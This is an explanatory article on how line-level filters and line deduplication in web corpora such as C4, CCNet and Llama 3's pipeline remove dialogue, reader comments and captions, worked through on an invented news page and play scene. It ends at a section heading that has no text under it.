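# Line-level removal in web-corpus cleaning, and what it does to dialogue, comments and captions

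## How a web page becomes lines of training text

Line-level removal is a step in cleaning web text for language models. A program checks a web page's text line by line, deletes the lines that look like menus, buttons or notices, and keeps the rest. Google's C4 corpus kept only lines that end with sentence punctuation. RefinedWeb, the web corpus behind the Falcon models, deleted counters, lines in capitals and lines of a single word. Such rules have to run over billions of pages, so they use tests that take little computation, such as checking a line's last character or length, and don't consider its meaning. They remove menu entries, but they can also remove a line of dialogue, a reader's comment or a photo caption before the page enters the training data.

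### Where the text comes from

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) names Common Crawl among the sources of that text. It describes the usual aim at this stage as removing much of the text through a series of filters and keeping only what is deemed "high-quality", a standard set by the people who write the filters.

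Common Crawl is a non-profit that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives the collection away. Its *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data* puts the total at over 300 billion pages. Its *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the crawl of 5 to 18 October alone holds 2.16 billion pages from 41.4 million hosts.

Some text is lost before cleaning begins. The crawler reaches only public pages, and Pew Research Center warns in its *Methodology* (2026), written for a study that sampled 490,000 of them, that sites with a paywall or a login are probably underrepresented. A members-only forum is therefore likely to be missing. The crawler also cuts off very large files, at 1 MiB until March 2025 and at 5 MiB since, so the end of a long page can be lost.

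Common Crawl supplies each page both as raw HTML and as plain text. According to *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (Common Crawl, 2024), a WARC (Web ARChive) file stores what the server sent, including the HTML. A WET (WARC Encapsulated Text) file holds only the body text, without code, images or other media. *Whirlwind Tour of Common Crawl's Datasets using Python* (Common Crawl, 2024) shows one page, the Aragonese Wikipedia's article on Escopete, in both formats. The WARC file contains the crawler's request, the server's response with the full HTML, and a metadata record. The WET file has a single record for the page, containing the extracted text.

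Extraction turns a page's HTML into plain text. Common Crawl's own extractor is simple. When Smatanik (2016) asked how it worked in the mailing-list thread *WARC to WET transformation (HTML to plain text)*, Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl pointed him to the code and said that the extraction "is not perfect" and that better tools existed. Four years later, another member asked whether the code removes boilerplate, which is page text other than content, such as menus, cookie notices and share buttons. Tom Morris, who had worked on a different extractor that does remove it, replied that Common Crawl's code "just strips HTML tags".

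*DataComp-LM* (2024) compared WET with two extractors that work from the HTML, trafilatura and resiliparse, on about 900,000 pages. Both produced documents that were on average at most half as long as the WET versions. The WET versions had many additional lines, such as navigation bars and copyright statements, "with seemingly little value for pretraining". That judgement came from reading examples; the comparison did not count the text that the extractors left out by kind. Resiliparse kept about 10% more text than trafilatura. Some of the extra text was useful, namely section titles and dates, which are also short lines.

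*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) trained models on trafilatura's output and on WET text, with 28 billion tokens, almost no other filtering and no deduplication. The model trained on trafilatura's output did clearly better. This is decent evidence that extraction matters, but the experiment compared whole extractions, so the scores don't show which of the dropped lines should have been removed.

People use WET mostly because it is small. In the October 2026 crawl, the compressed WARC files take up 86.19 TiB and the WET files 5.85 TiB, a ratio of nearly fifteen to one, and using WARC also means parsing the HTML. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), on building an Arabic model, describes WET as more convenient and requiring less computing, and WARC as giving cleaner text, but calls the practical gain from WARC uncertain for Arabic. C4 started from WET. RefinedWeb and FineWeb used the extractor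 trafilatura, as *AICC* (2025) notes, while DCLM and Dolma used resiliparse. These differences matter because a line-level rule can delete only text that the extractor kept, and an extractor may already have dropped comments or captions.

### What a line is

HTML describes how a page should look. As *AICC* points out, it is a poor guide to what the text is for, and a program cannot reliably tell from the tags which words belong to the article and which to the sidebar. An extractor discards the tags and has to determine where one piece of text ends and the next begins.

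A text extractor usually uses the page's HTML tags to decide where to break lines. A paragraph, heading, list item or caption is a block and gets its own line, whereas bold type or a link inside a paragraph does not break the line. According to the documentation of Inscriptis, an HTML-to-text converter, a block of text usually corresponds to one line of output. A line is therefore a stretch of extracted text between two newline characters, regardless of how it looked on the screen. A two-hundred-word paragraph and the word "Share" on a button each count as one line.

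Programs differ in where they break the text. *Add line-breaks when parsing HTML block-level elements*, a change request for the open-source web crawler Apache Nutch, describes a parser that put no newline between two adjacent containers on a page. The developers later added the breaks. *esCorpius* (2022), which introduced a Spanish web corpus, similarly reports that WET text is often split into unconnected pieces or merged with unrelated text.

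A rule that checks the end of a line depends on where the extractor put the line break. If the extractor joins the word "Share" to the last sentence of a paragraph, the paragraph no longer ends in a full stop. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) found a similar effect on whole pages. It extracted the same crawled pages with resiliparse, trafilatura and a third tool, jusText, and different pages survived even though each version went through the same filtering and deduplication.

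### Leaving out a page, or part of one

A document is all the text extracted from one web page. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an 800-gigabyte training corpus, explains that filtering whole documents is not enough to clean WET text, because much of what is wrong with it is boilerplate inside documents that are otherwise fine. A filter that judges whole documents can only keep a good article together with its menu and footer, or discard all three. *The Pile* went back to the HTML and used a stricter extractor. Other corpus builders kept the extracted text and edited it line by line.

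Albalak and colleagues draw the same distinction in general terms, between methods that alter the dataset and methods that alter the data point. Let a document be a sequence of lines, x = (ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓₙ).

- A document-level filter computes one value for the whole, f(x), which is 0 or 1. If it is 0 the document goes; if it is 1 the document stays exactly as it was.
- A line-level rule computes a value r(ℓᵢ) for each line, again 0 or 1. The output is a new document x′ made of the lines with r(ℓᵢ) = 1, in their old order. (Some rules edit a line instead of deleting it, and some look beyond the line itself, but this is the basic form.)

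Pipelines commonly chain several such steps. In an example from Albalak and colleagues, a simple filter first removes undesirable documents, a cleaning step then removes undesirable content from the remaining documents, and a last step sets how many times each document appears in the training data.

Under the second definition, a rule of this basic form evaluates each line on its own, so it treats a given line the same way in a menu and in the middle of an interview. The definition also makes x′ ordinary text. Where the rule removed three lines, only a newline now separates the lines on either side, as with any two neighbouring paragraphs. Unless the pipeline's designers add a marker or keep a log, there is no way to tell this break from a paragraph break that the writer intended.

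The result of line-level removal may be called partial erasure, in which some kinds of passage disappear from a document while the rest of its text stays in the corpus. This is harder to notice than the loss of a whole page, which anyone with a list of the corpus's addresses can check for. A page that has lost lines is still listed as kept and looks complete, so someone has to fetch the original and compare the two to find the gap.

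Line-level removal may well be gentler than removing whole pages, since a filter that discarded every page containing a menu would discard most of the web, including interviews and comment threads. But its losses could fall mostly on certain kinds of text. Losing a random sample of lines would matter little in a large corpus, but if the deleted lines are mostly speech or reader comments, the corpus keeps many news reports and little of what people said in them or wrote below them.

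### Why the line

Designers had good reason to cut at the newline, because boilerplate sits on its own lines. A menu entry, a share button and a copyright notice are each separate blocks in the HTML, so deleting the line removes the whole item and nothing else. The newline is also a single character, which a program can find immediately in nearly any language. Cutting by sentence would need a program that recognises sentences, which is slower and makes mistakes.

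The same layout habits also put speech, comments and captions on lines of their own. English-language news and fiction usually start a new paragraph when the speaker changes, so a one-word answer gets its own line. A comment sits in its own container below the article, and a caption in its own element under the picture. Many captions and comments have no full stop.

Short text is also harder to classify. According to NVIDIA's description of jusText, which its data-preparation software includes, a program can often classify long blocks with high confidence but needs to adjust for context with shorter ones. A rule that looks at only one line cannot make that adjustment.

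### A sample page

The following table shows an invented news page, short enough to try a rule on by hand. Each row is one line of extracted text. The line numbers, word counts and labels are not part of the page.

| Line | Text | Words | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ferry stopped running on Monday, and the island's only shop was empty by noon. | 15 | narration |
| 2 | “We heard nothing from the company,” said Ana Ruiz, who runs the shop. | 13 | speech, with its speaker |
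| 3 | “They left us here with no bread and no milk.” | 10 | speech |
| 4 | "Nobody even phoned." | 3 | speech |
| 5 | “Nobody?” | 1 | speech |
| 6 | Ana Ruiz outside her shop on Monday | 7 | caption |
| 7 | The company said the engine would be repaired within ten days. | 11 | narration |
| 8 | The council has chartered a fishing boat to bring food until then. | 12 | narration |
| 9 | 3 comments | 2 | counter |
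| 10 | my nan is stuck over there lol | 7 | comment |
| 11 | SAME HERE | 2 | comment |
| 12 | no idea when its coming back... | 6 | comment |

The page has 89 words: 38 in narration, 27 in the four lines with speech, 15 in the comments, 7 in the caption and 2 in the comment counter on line 9, which is the only boilerplate. Real pages have far more boilerplate and seldom have so many kinds of text in so few words, so these proportions are not estimates for the web.

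The punctuation is deliberate. Lines 2, 3 and 5 have curly quotation marks, which publishing systems typically produce, and line 4 has the straight ones that come from a plain keyboard. Most readers will not notice the difference, but a program treats the closing marks of lines 3 and 4 as two different characters, and a rule may well accept one and not the other. Line 12 ends in three full stops because its writer is trailing off, but websites often end shortened teasers the same way.

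If we delete only line 2 by hand, line 3 comes right after the mention of the empty shop, as a complaint with no speaker about a "they" that could be anyone. Ana Ruiz first appears in a caption. The text still reads like a slightly clumsy news item, and someone who had never seen the original would have no particular reason to think a line was missing.

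## C4: keeping only lines that end like sentences

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web text that Google built in 2019 to train its language model T5. Its cleaning code applies a terminal-punctuation rule, which deletes every line that does not end in a full stop, a question mark, an exclamation mark or a straight double quotation mark. The rule removes menu entries because they rarely end in a full stop. It also removes many captions and comments for the same reason, and much printed speech because it ends in a quotation mark that the code does not recognise.

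### Why Google built it

T5 was as much a survey of pretraining methods as a model. Researchers had published many such methods in 2018 and 2019, and Google Research's *Exploring Transfer Learning with T5* (2020) explains that the pace made it hard to tell which improvements mattered most. The team therefore started from one fixed setup, changed one part at a time, and compared the scores.

In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues wanted to measure, among other things, how the quality, character and size of the training text affect a model. They needed enough text that a model would never have to train on the same passage twice. Common Crawl offered about 20 terabytes of extracted text a month. They downloaded the WET text for April 2019 and judged most of it to be gibberish, duplicates, or boilerplate such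 as menus and error messages, rather than natural language. They also wanted to remove offensive language, placeholder text and source code, which seemed unlikely to help with the tasks in their survey, such as summarising news, answering questions about a passage and translating.

Researchers designed the filters for one project, with a particular set of tests in mind. The filtered corpus was about 750 GB, and other teams later trained models on it too.

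### The tests, in order

Raffel and colleagues describe the filters in a short list. The code is more exact, and in a few places it does something different. Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, for a time distributed a copy of version 2.3.0. Its central function, `clean_page`, splits a page's text at the newlines, trims the spaces from each line, and puts the lines through these tests one after another:

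| Order | What the function looks for | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a word above a maximum length | the line goes |
| 2 | citation marks | the marks go, the line stays |
| 3 | no end mark, or three full stops at the end | the line goes |
| 4 | fewer words than the minimum | the line goes |
| 5 | "lorem ipsum" | the page goes |
| 6 | "javascript" | the line goes |
| 7 | an opening curly bracket | the page goes |
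| 8 | a policy phrase, such as "use of cookies" | the line goes |
| 9 | a word on the bad-words list | the page goes |
| 10 | fewer sentences on the whole page than the minimum | the page goes |

Tests 3 and 4 probably do most of the work on ordinary pages. In the notation of the previous section, and leaving the rarer tests aside, the line-level rule is

r(ℓ) = 1 if ℓ ends in one of the four end marks, does not end in "...", and has at least m words; otherwise r(ℓ) = 0.

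C4 then keeps the page if the remaining lines, x′, contain at least n sentences in total. Published accounts give different values for m and n.

The first test catches long unbroken strings, such as encoded data. The second is for Wikipedia and similar sites. The function removes bracketed footnote numbers, "[edit]" and "[citation needed]", so that a paragraph ending in a full stop and a footnote still passes the end-mark test. A small flaw is that the function trims spaces only before it removes these marks. If a space separates the full stop from the footnote number, the line ends in a space after the removal, and the next test deletes it.

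C4's filter removes lines that end in three full stops, even though it accepts a single full stop. The code includes no explanation for this, but the rule is probably meant to remove shortened teasers.

The "javascript" test exists because many pages carry a notice asking the reader to enable JavaScript. The policy test looks for six phrases: "terms of use", "privacy policy", "cookie policy", "uses cookies", "use of cookies" and "use cookies". Both tests apply regardless of what the line is about, so if a news report covers a lawsuit over a company's privacy policy, a long paragraph that contains the phrase "privacy policy" is removed in full. NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.stages.text.modifiers.string.c4* documents a version of the policy rule for people who build corpora today.

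Tests 5, 7 and 9 discard the entire page, but they run inside the loop over lines. The function moves on as soon as a line fails a test, so these three apply only to lines that have already passed the end-mark and length tests. Raffel and colleagues write that they removed any page with a curly bracket. In this version of the code, however, a line of program code that ends in a bracket or a semicolon fails test 3 and is removed before the function checks it for curly brackets, so the page is kept.

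The order of the tests also affects how much the function removes when a comment contains a bad word. If an obscene comment under a news article doesn't end with a full stop, the function deletes that line and keeps the article. If it does, the line passes test 3 and reaches test 9, and the function discards the whole page, including the article and every other comment. An adaptation of this code for Dutch, also hosted by Hugging Face, runs the bad-words check first, on the full text, so either comment would cause the whole page to be discarded.

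Before `clean_page` runs, the pipeline drops any page of more than 190,000 characters, roughly 30,000 English words, so a very long comment thread on a single page never reaches the line tests. After `clean_page`, the pipeline deletes lines that occur more than once, and then keeps only pages that a language detector rates at least 99% likely to be English. The detector runs only on the lines that survived, because cleaning may change a page's main language, according to a comment in the code.

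### Three words or five

The minimums for words per line and sentences per page matter for speech because so many replies are short. The October 2019 version of the T5 paper gives neither, while the 2023 revision gives five words per line and three sentences per page. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) instead gives three words per line and five sentences per page, as does the Dutch adaptation. The 2023 revision of the T5 paper also lists the citation and policy rules, which are in the code but not in the 2019 text.

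Somebody may have swapped the numbers, or Google may have changed them between releases. The dataset catalogue for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists five versions of the C4 code, from 2.2.0 to 3.1.0, all marked "No release notes". The Dutch code can't settle the question because its developers also changed other things. The corpus could, at least for the copy most people use. If that copy contains lines of three or four words, the code that produced it did not require five.

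A line containing only "I don't know." or "Nobody even phoned." survives a three-word minimum but not a five-word minimum. Both minimums remove one-word and two-word answers that stand on their own line. The pair with the lower word minimum has the higher sentence minimum, five per page instead of three, so it discards some short pages that the other pair would keep. Neither pair is stricter overall, so the sample page below shows the effect of both.

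### Why speech is exposed

The fourth end mark in the code is the straight double quotation mark, evidently included to keep speech. Raffel and colleagues call it an "end quotation mark", so someone who had read only their description would assume that it covered the curly closing mark used in books and newspapers. But the code doesn't accept curly marks or convert them to straight ones before the test, so it removes lines that end with them. This looks like an oversight rather than a decision about dialogue.

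The table shows what the end-mark test does with one short remark, depending on how a publisher sets it.

| How the line ends | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| straight double quotation mark | "We waited all night." | stays |
| curly double quotation mark | “We waited all night.” | goes |
| single quotation mark, straight or curly | ‘We waited all night.’ | goes |
| dash, in a text without quotation marks | We waited all— | goes |
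| three full stops | We waited all... | goes |
| three full stops and a straight double mark | "We waited all..." | stays |
| speaker named after the speech | “We waited all night,” she said. | stays |
| speaker named before the speech | She said: “We waited all night.” | goes |

C4 removes lines that end in a single quotation mark, which British publishers often use for speech. A novel printed in that style loses every paragraph that ends with someone's words. C4 also removes lines that end in an ellipsis typed as one character, because it doesn't count that character as an end mark.

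In the last two rows, a reporter quotes a woman and names her as the speaker, and only the word order differs. A line that ends with the reporter's words ends in a full stop, so the rule keeps all of it, including the quotation. If the quotation comes last, the rule removes the whole line, including any narration before it, such as two sentences of background at the start of the paragraph.

C4 can remove the end of a speech that runs over several paragraphs. English printers usually put the closing quotation mark only at the end of the last paragraph. If the marks are curly, C4 therefore keeps the earlier paragraphs, which end in a full stop, and removes the last one, which ends in a curly mark.

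All of this comes from reading the code. The size of the loss depends on how many web pages use curly quotation marks and how often their paragraphs end with speech. Neither Raffel and colleagues nor Dodge and colleagues give a figure for the loss. A site that uses straight double quotation marks loses only very short replies and speech that trails off without a closing mark.

Whether a comment survives depends on how its writer punctuates. The rule keeps "I completely agree with this article." but removes the same comment without the full stop, as well as comments that end in a smiley or a closing bracket. The comments left in C4 are therefore probably better punctuated than comments in general, which could affect what a model learns about informal writing. However, this is an inference from the rule, and nobody has checked it against the corpus.

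A caption written as a full sentence can pass, unless a photographer's credit follows on the same line, because the line then ends in a name. Most headlines fail because they have no end punctuation. One exception is "Beginners BBQ Class Taking Place in Missoula!", the first line of the example record in C4's dataset description on Hugging Face. The filter kept it because it ends in an exclamation mark. Without that mark, the headline would have been removed and the text would have started with "Do you want to get better at making delicious BBQ?"

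The rule checks only the end of a line, so if the extractor splits a sentence across two lines, it can also remove the first half, which has no end mark, and keep the second. A sample that a user uploaded to Hugging Face under C4's name includes the line "high-fire stoneware making it ideal art for everyday use." Its beginning is evidently missing. The upload is too loosely documented to prove that C4's rule removed it, but the rule would leave this kind of remnant.

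### The sample page

With a minimum of three words and five sentences, the function does the following to the ferry story.

- Lines 1, 7 and 8 are plain narration with a full stop, and they stay.
- Line 2 is speech, but it ends in "who runs the shop." and stays.
- Line 3, about the bread and the milk, ends in a curly mark and goes.
- Line 4 has straight marks and exactly three words, so it stays.
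- Line 5, “Nobody?”, ends in a curly mark. It would have been too short anyway.
- Line 6, the caption, has no end mark and goes.
- Line 9, the comment counter, goes, which is what the rule is for.
- Lines 10 and 11 have no end mark, line 12 ends in three full stops, and all three comments go.

That leaves 54 of the 89 words. All 38 words of narration survive. The caption and the comments lose everything. People on the page speak 20 words aloud, if we leave out the narrator's part of line 2, and 9 of those are left. What remains reads smoothly:

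> The ferry stopped running on Monday, and the island's only shop was empty by noon.
> “We heard nothing from the company,” said Ana Ruiz, who runs the shop.
> "Nobody even phoned."
> The company said the engine would be repaired within ten days.
> The council has chartered a fishing boat to bring food until then.

After filtering, Ana Ruiz complains about a missing phone call. Her complaint that the company left the island without food is gone, though a reader might still infer it from the mention of the council's boat.

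These five lines contain exactly five sentences, the minimum needed to pass the final test. Under the other pair of minimums, five words per line and three sentences per page, line 4 is also removed because it is too short. The remaining 51 words form four sentences, so the page still passes.

The page is so close to the cutoff that typography can determine whether it is kept. The next table shows the results of repeating the run with the same words but different quotation marks.

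| Quotation marks on the page | 3 words, 5 sentences | 5 words, 3 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| mixed, as in the sample | 54 words stay | 51 words stay |
| all straight | 64 words stay | 61 words stay |
| all curly | the page goes | 51 words stay |

If line 4 had curly marks like its neighbours, the function would delete it, count four sentences, and discard the whole page, including the narration, for falling below the five-sentence minimum. Removing lines can therefore cause a whole page to be lost, because the page filter counts only the sentences that remain. Short articles made up largely of quotations are most at risk, since each deleted reply brings them closer to the minimum. An interview whose answers all end in curly marks could be dropped entirely, which would leave no gap in any surviving document.

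The ferry story has full paragraphs of narration to carry it. A play has almost none. Take an invented scene in which each speaker's name stands on its own line above the speech. Mara asks, "Where is the boat?" Tom answers, "It left an hour ago." Mara says, "You said you would hold it." Tom replies, "I said I would try." The script itself has no quotation marks, so every speech ends in a full stop or a question mark, and with a three-word minimum all four stay. The names have no end mark, so all four go. The corpus then has this:

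> Where is the boat? / It left an hour ago. / You said you would hold it. / I said I would try.

(The slashes stand for newlines.) All the spoken words remain, but nothing shows that two people are speaking. In the training data, the scene reads as one person asking a question, answering it, and then arguing with themselves. With a five-word minimum, the filter also removes Mara's question, which has only four words, so the scene opens with an answer. The filter would remove a stage direction in round brackets under either setting, because a closing bracket is not an end mark.

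Whether the speakers' names survive depends on the layout. If the script had put each name and a colon on the same line as the speech, the line would end in the speech's punctuation and the filter would keep the name too. Interview transcripts vary in the same way. Writers choose between these layouts without knowing that the choice can affect whether a future model can tell the speakers apart.

### How much text went

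Google published code for building C4, but running it cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues therefore hosted a copy that anyone could download, in versions with different amounts of filtering. The sizes of these versions are the best public figures for the overall effect of the cleaning. The last column is the ratio of the other two.

| Version | Documents | Tokens | Tokens per document |
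|---|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion | about 1,270 |
| all filters except the bad-words list | 395 million | 198 billion | about 500 |
| all filters | 365 million | 156 billion | about 430 |

Cleaning removed about 89% of the tokens and 67% of the documents. The average document in the finished corpus is a third as long as the average before cleaning. These figures don't show that the line rules cut two thirds of each page.

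The averages are hard to compare because they describe different sets of pages. If a filter discards long pages more often than short ones, the average falls even if the remaining pages are unchanged. The bad-words list shows how strong this effect can be, because it removes whole pages and never individual lines. Between the second row and the third, switching it on removes about 30 million documents and 42 billion tokens. That is about 1,400 tokens per removed document, nearly three times the average in the second row. This makes sense, since a long page has more chances to contain a word on the list. The filter therefore lowers the average by about 70 tokens without editing any page.

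The curly-bracket filter probably works in the same direction, for the same reason. The sentence minimum works in the opposite direction, because it raises the average by discarding short pages. The figures also reflect the deletion of repeated lines. The pages counted in the first row are not quite the ones that entered the cleaning, because the language check ran on full text for that version and on cleaned text for the others. An English article surrounded by menus in another language could fail the check before cleaning and pass it afterwards.

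Even where the fall in length does come from deleted lines, much of the deleted text must be boilerplate, since C4 started from WET text. Successful cleaning would also shorten the text sharply, as it did in the *DataComp-LM* comparison of extractors.

We would need a count of the deleted lines by kind, such as menu entries, captions and turns of speech, but no published audit of C4 appears to contain one. Raffel and colleagues report no totals for deleted lines. Dodge and colleagues argue that anyone who documents a web corpus should also examine what the filters excluded, but their own examination covers only the bad-words list. They sorted a random sample of 100,000 documents discarded by that filter into 50 clusters by topic. Documents in largely sexual clusters made up 31% of the sample, while other clusters dealt with subjects such as medicine and law. They also estimated the dialect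 of each document and found that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English.

That result is about a different kind of rule, so it isn't evidence about quotation marks. It does show that a crude filter can remove much more of some kinds of writing than of others, and that nobody would know without checking. Dodge and colleagues could check because they had versions of the corpus with and without the list. They did not host a version that lacks only the terminal-punctuation rule.

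Google's code could provide a rough count, because it keeps a running total for each reason it deletes a line: too long a word, no end mark, too few words, "javascript", or a policy phrase. However, the end-mark total includes lines that end in an ellipsis and leaves out lines that had already failed an earlier test. It also doesn't separate menu entries from readers' comments. A better method would be to match pages by address between the unfiltered and filtered versions, list the lines missing from the filtered one, and have people or a program label a sample. Lines deleted as repeats would have to be separated out, but the work is feasible and would replace much of the guesswork in this subject.

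### The case for the rule

Google's designers had more text than they could use. Their standard model trained on about 34 billion tokens, a fraction of C4, and even a run sixteen times as long did not get through the corpus once. With so much text, discarding good lines does little harm as long as the remaining lines are better on average. Recovering lost captions would have taken effort and brought no measurable benefit.

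The T5 paper also tested how much text its model needed. Cutting C4 to about half a billion tokens and repeating it 64 times barely changed the scores, which went from 83.28 to 82.87 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and from 71.36 to 72.03 on its harder successor, SuperGLUE. The supply of text was therefore not the limit for a model of this size. Heavier repetition lowered scores substantially, and the paper warned that larger models might suffer more from it.

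The main evidence for the filters is a comparison by Raffel and colleagues. They trained two models of the same design, each with 220 million parameters, for the same training length. One was trained on C4 and the other on a version with all cleaning except the language check switched off. They then fine-tuned each model on the test tasks, training it a little further on examples of each task.

| Test | C4 (745 GB) | Unfiltered (6.1 TB) |
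|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 83.28 | 81.46 |
| SuperGLUE | 71.36 | 68.04 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 80.88 | 78.78 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries) | 19.24 | 19.14 |
| English to German | 26.98 | 26.55 |
| English to French | 39.82 | 39.34 |
| English to Romanian | 27.65 | 27.21 |

With the same training budget, a model trained on C4 scores higher on every test than one trained on the uncleaned crawl, which is full of website menus. The gap is over three points on SuperGLUE but only a tenth of a point on news summaries. This is good evidence that cleaning the crawl was worth doing, even though it also removed dialogue.

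The comparison with the unfiltered version is much weaker evidence for the terminal-punctuation rule in particular. The unfiltered version lacks all the cleaning steps, including deduplication, the bad-words filter and the removal of policy phrases, and any of these could account for most of the gain. The punctuation rule might have helped a lot, done nothing, or even done harm that the other filters made up for. Later corpus builders tested it separately.

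The choice of tests also limits what the result shows. The tests lean towards edited prose, such as news articles to summarise and Wikipedia passages to answer questions about. None of them requires a model to write dialogue or follow a comment thread, so a model could have become worse at either and still scored higher on all seven.

Another comparison in the same paper suggests that such losses could matter. Raffel and colleagues also trained the model on only 20 GB of text from Wikipedia and a collection of e-books. This version scored 73.24 on SuperGLUE, compared with 71.36 for the one trained on C4. Almost all of the difference came from MultiRC, a reading test within SuperGLUE, where the share of questions with a fully correct answer rose from 25.78% to 50.93%. MultiRC takes more of its passages from fiction than from any other source, and the e-books were also fiction. Likewise, restricting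 C4 to news sites raised the score on ReCoRD, a reading test built from news articles, from 68.16 to 73.72.

Both experiments show that a model's scores on one kind of text can depend heavily on how much of that kind was in its training data, though neither isolates dialogue, since fiction differs from web pages in many ways besides dialogue. Raffel and colleagues drew that conclusion about training data for whole domains, but did not ask whether their own line filter had changed the mixture inside each page.

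## Deleting lines that occur on other pages

A line that passes C4's punctuation and length tests can still be deleted if it also appears on another page. This step, cross-page line deduplication, finds boilerplate by counting repeats, so it needs no description of what a menu looks like. A cookie notice, for example, appears on thousands of pages. But many people have also typed "What do you mean by that?" without copying each other, and comparing lines alone doesn't distinguish their question from a cookie notice.

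### How C4's code does it

In the copy of Google's code that Hugging Face distributed, deduplication follows the line tests and has four steps:

1. The code puts each surviving line in lower case and computes its hash, a short code that is in practice the same only for identical text.
2. For each hash, it collects the addresses of all the pages that contain the line.
3. It picks one of those pages to keep the line, and marks the line for deletion on all the others.
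4. It deletes the marked lines, along with any line that repeats an earlier one on the same page. Then it counts the page's sentences again and discards the page if there are too few.

In step 3, the code also hashes the addresses of the pages that share a line, and the page with the lowest value keeps the line. Each of k pages has a 1 in k chance of being picked, but a page's hash is the same for every line. If three sites carry an agency report line for line, one of them therefore keeps every line and the other two lose the whole report. So the rule also removes copied articles whole, rather than scattering their sentences over the three pages.

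Keeping one copy of each line preserves 1/k of the occurrences of a line found on k pages. For a type of text with T lines, D of them distinct, it preserves D/T of the lines.

Suppose 1,000 pages each contain a short story with the line "What do you mean by that?" and one sentence of narration that occurs nowhere else.

| Line | Copies before | Copies after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| the stock reply | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
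| the narrative sentences | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

In 999 of the stories, somebody now answers a question that nobody asked.

The code can remove every copy of a repeated line. It lists the copies to delete before it recounts each page's sentences, so if the page meant to keep the line then falls below the minimum number of sentences, the last copy is lost too.

After C4's line tests, the ferry story from the sample page has exactly five sentences, the minimum under one of the two published settings. If "Nobody even phoned." also appears on another page, and that page is chosen at random to keep the line, the ferry page drops to four sentences and is removed entirely. An unrelated page can therefore determine whether the corpus contains the story.

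Deleting lines that repeat within a page affects transcripts. If a witness answers "I don't remember." to five questions, each time on a separate line, the cleaned text keeps only one of those answers.

This harms conversation more than narration only if conversation repeats more, making D/T lower for speech. That seems likely, since greetings, thanks and short questions recur and most narrative sentences don't, but it is an inference rather than a count. Length probably matters too, in both speech and narration, because there are far fewer plausible three-word lines than forty-word paragraphs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, inspected samples of repeated web text at Tencent. Long repeats were more often templates or copied passages, while short ones were more mixed, including titles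 and common phrases. They warn that identical short texts may have arisen independently. They did not sort the repeats into speech and narration.

### One line or three sentences

The T5 paper describes a different rule, which discards all but one of any three-sentence span that occurs more than once. Taken literally, this would let two different conversations both keep "What do you mean by that?" unless the sentences around it were repeated too. The code compares whole lines, so the sentences around a one-sentence turn don't prevent its removal.

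For long paragraphs, however, the code removes less than the rule in the paper would. The rule would catch three copied sentences inside two otherwise different paragraphs, but the code misses them because the paragraphs as a whole don't match.

The code may once have been closer to the paper. According to a comment on the deletion function, a line with fewer sentences than `max_window_size` is compared in full, but the function has no such setting. If an earlier version did work that way, the three-sentence spans applied only to longer lines, and short turns could already be deleted. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that the paper's one-sentence summary left out short lines, which matter most for dialogue.

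### CCNet and Llama 3

Line deduplication is older than C4. Raffel and colleagues cite projects from 2013 and 2018 that used it. In *CCNet* (2019), Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues made it the first step of a Facebook AI pipeline for text in many languages. According to *LSHBloom* (2024), Meta later used CCNet to prepare data for its Llama models.

CCNet matches lines more loosely than C4 does. Besides lowercasing them, it replaces numbers with a placeholder and removes punctuation and accents. This is useful for matching "3 comments" with "47 comments", but it also matches "I was 12." with "I was 45.", which could be two people's answers to a question about their age.

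Comparing every page with every other takes a lot of memory, so CCNet works in blocks. Wenzek and colleagues split the February 2019 crawl into 1,600 shards of about 1.6 million pages each. Deleting lines repeated within one shard left 42% of its characters, and comparing the shard with 100 shards left 28%. They used 50 shards, about 3% of the crawl, so k here counts copies among roughly 80 million pages, not the whole web. They don't say whether they keep one copy of a repeated line.

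CCNet has no end-mark test, so it would treat the sample page differently from C4. The caption and two of the comments are unusual enough to survive, but "Nobody?", "3 comments" and "SAME HERE" almost certainly occur elsewhere among 80 million pages. If the page loses all three, 84 of its 89 words remain, compared with 54 or 51 under C4's line tests. On this page, at least, deleting repeated lines removes much less speech and comment text than checking each line's last character.

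Wang and colleagues group CCNet and Llama 3 together as pipelines with a fixed rule, which either keeps one copy or deletes text that appears more than a set number of times. Meta's Llama 3 pipeline (2024) did the latter, removing lines that appeared more than six times in a bucket of 30 million documents. Meta's researchers checked the results by hand and reported that this step removed frequent, high-quality text as well as leftover menus and cookie warnings. They kept it because their evaluations showed strong improvements.

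The next table compares three rules, assuming all the pages are in the same bucket. The last row is a version from a 2025 experiment described below.

| Rule | Line on 1 page | Line on 5 pages | Line on 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4's code: keep one copy | 1 stays | 1 stays | 1 stays |
| Llama 3: delete lines with more than six copies | 1 stays | 5 stay | none stays |
| delete every repeated line | 1 stays | none stays | none stays |

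Llama 3's threshold keeps a phrase that only a handful of people used. But it removes more copies of the most common replies than C4 does, at least if it deletes every copy of a line above the limit, as the description implies. Copies are counted within each bucket, so if the 1,000 copies were spread evenly over 200 buckets, each would contain five, and all of them would stay.

### Benefits and costs

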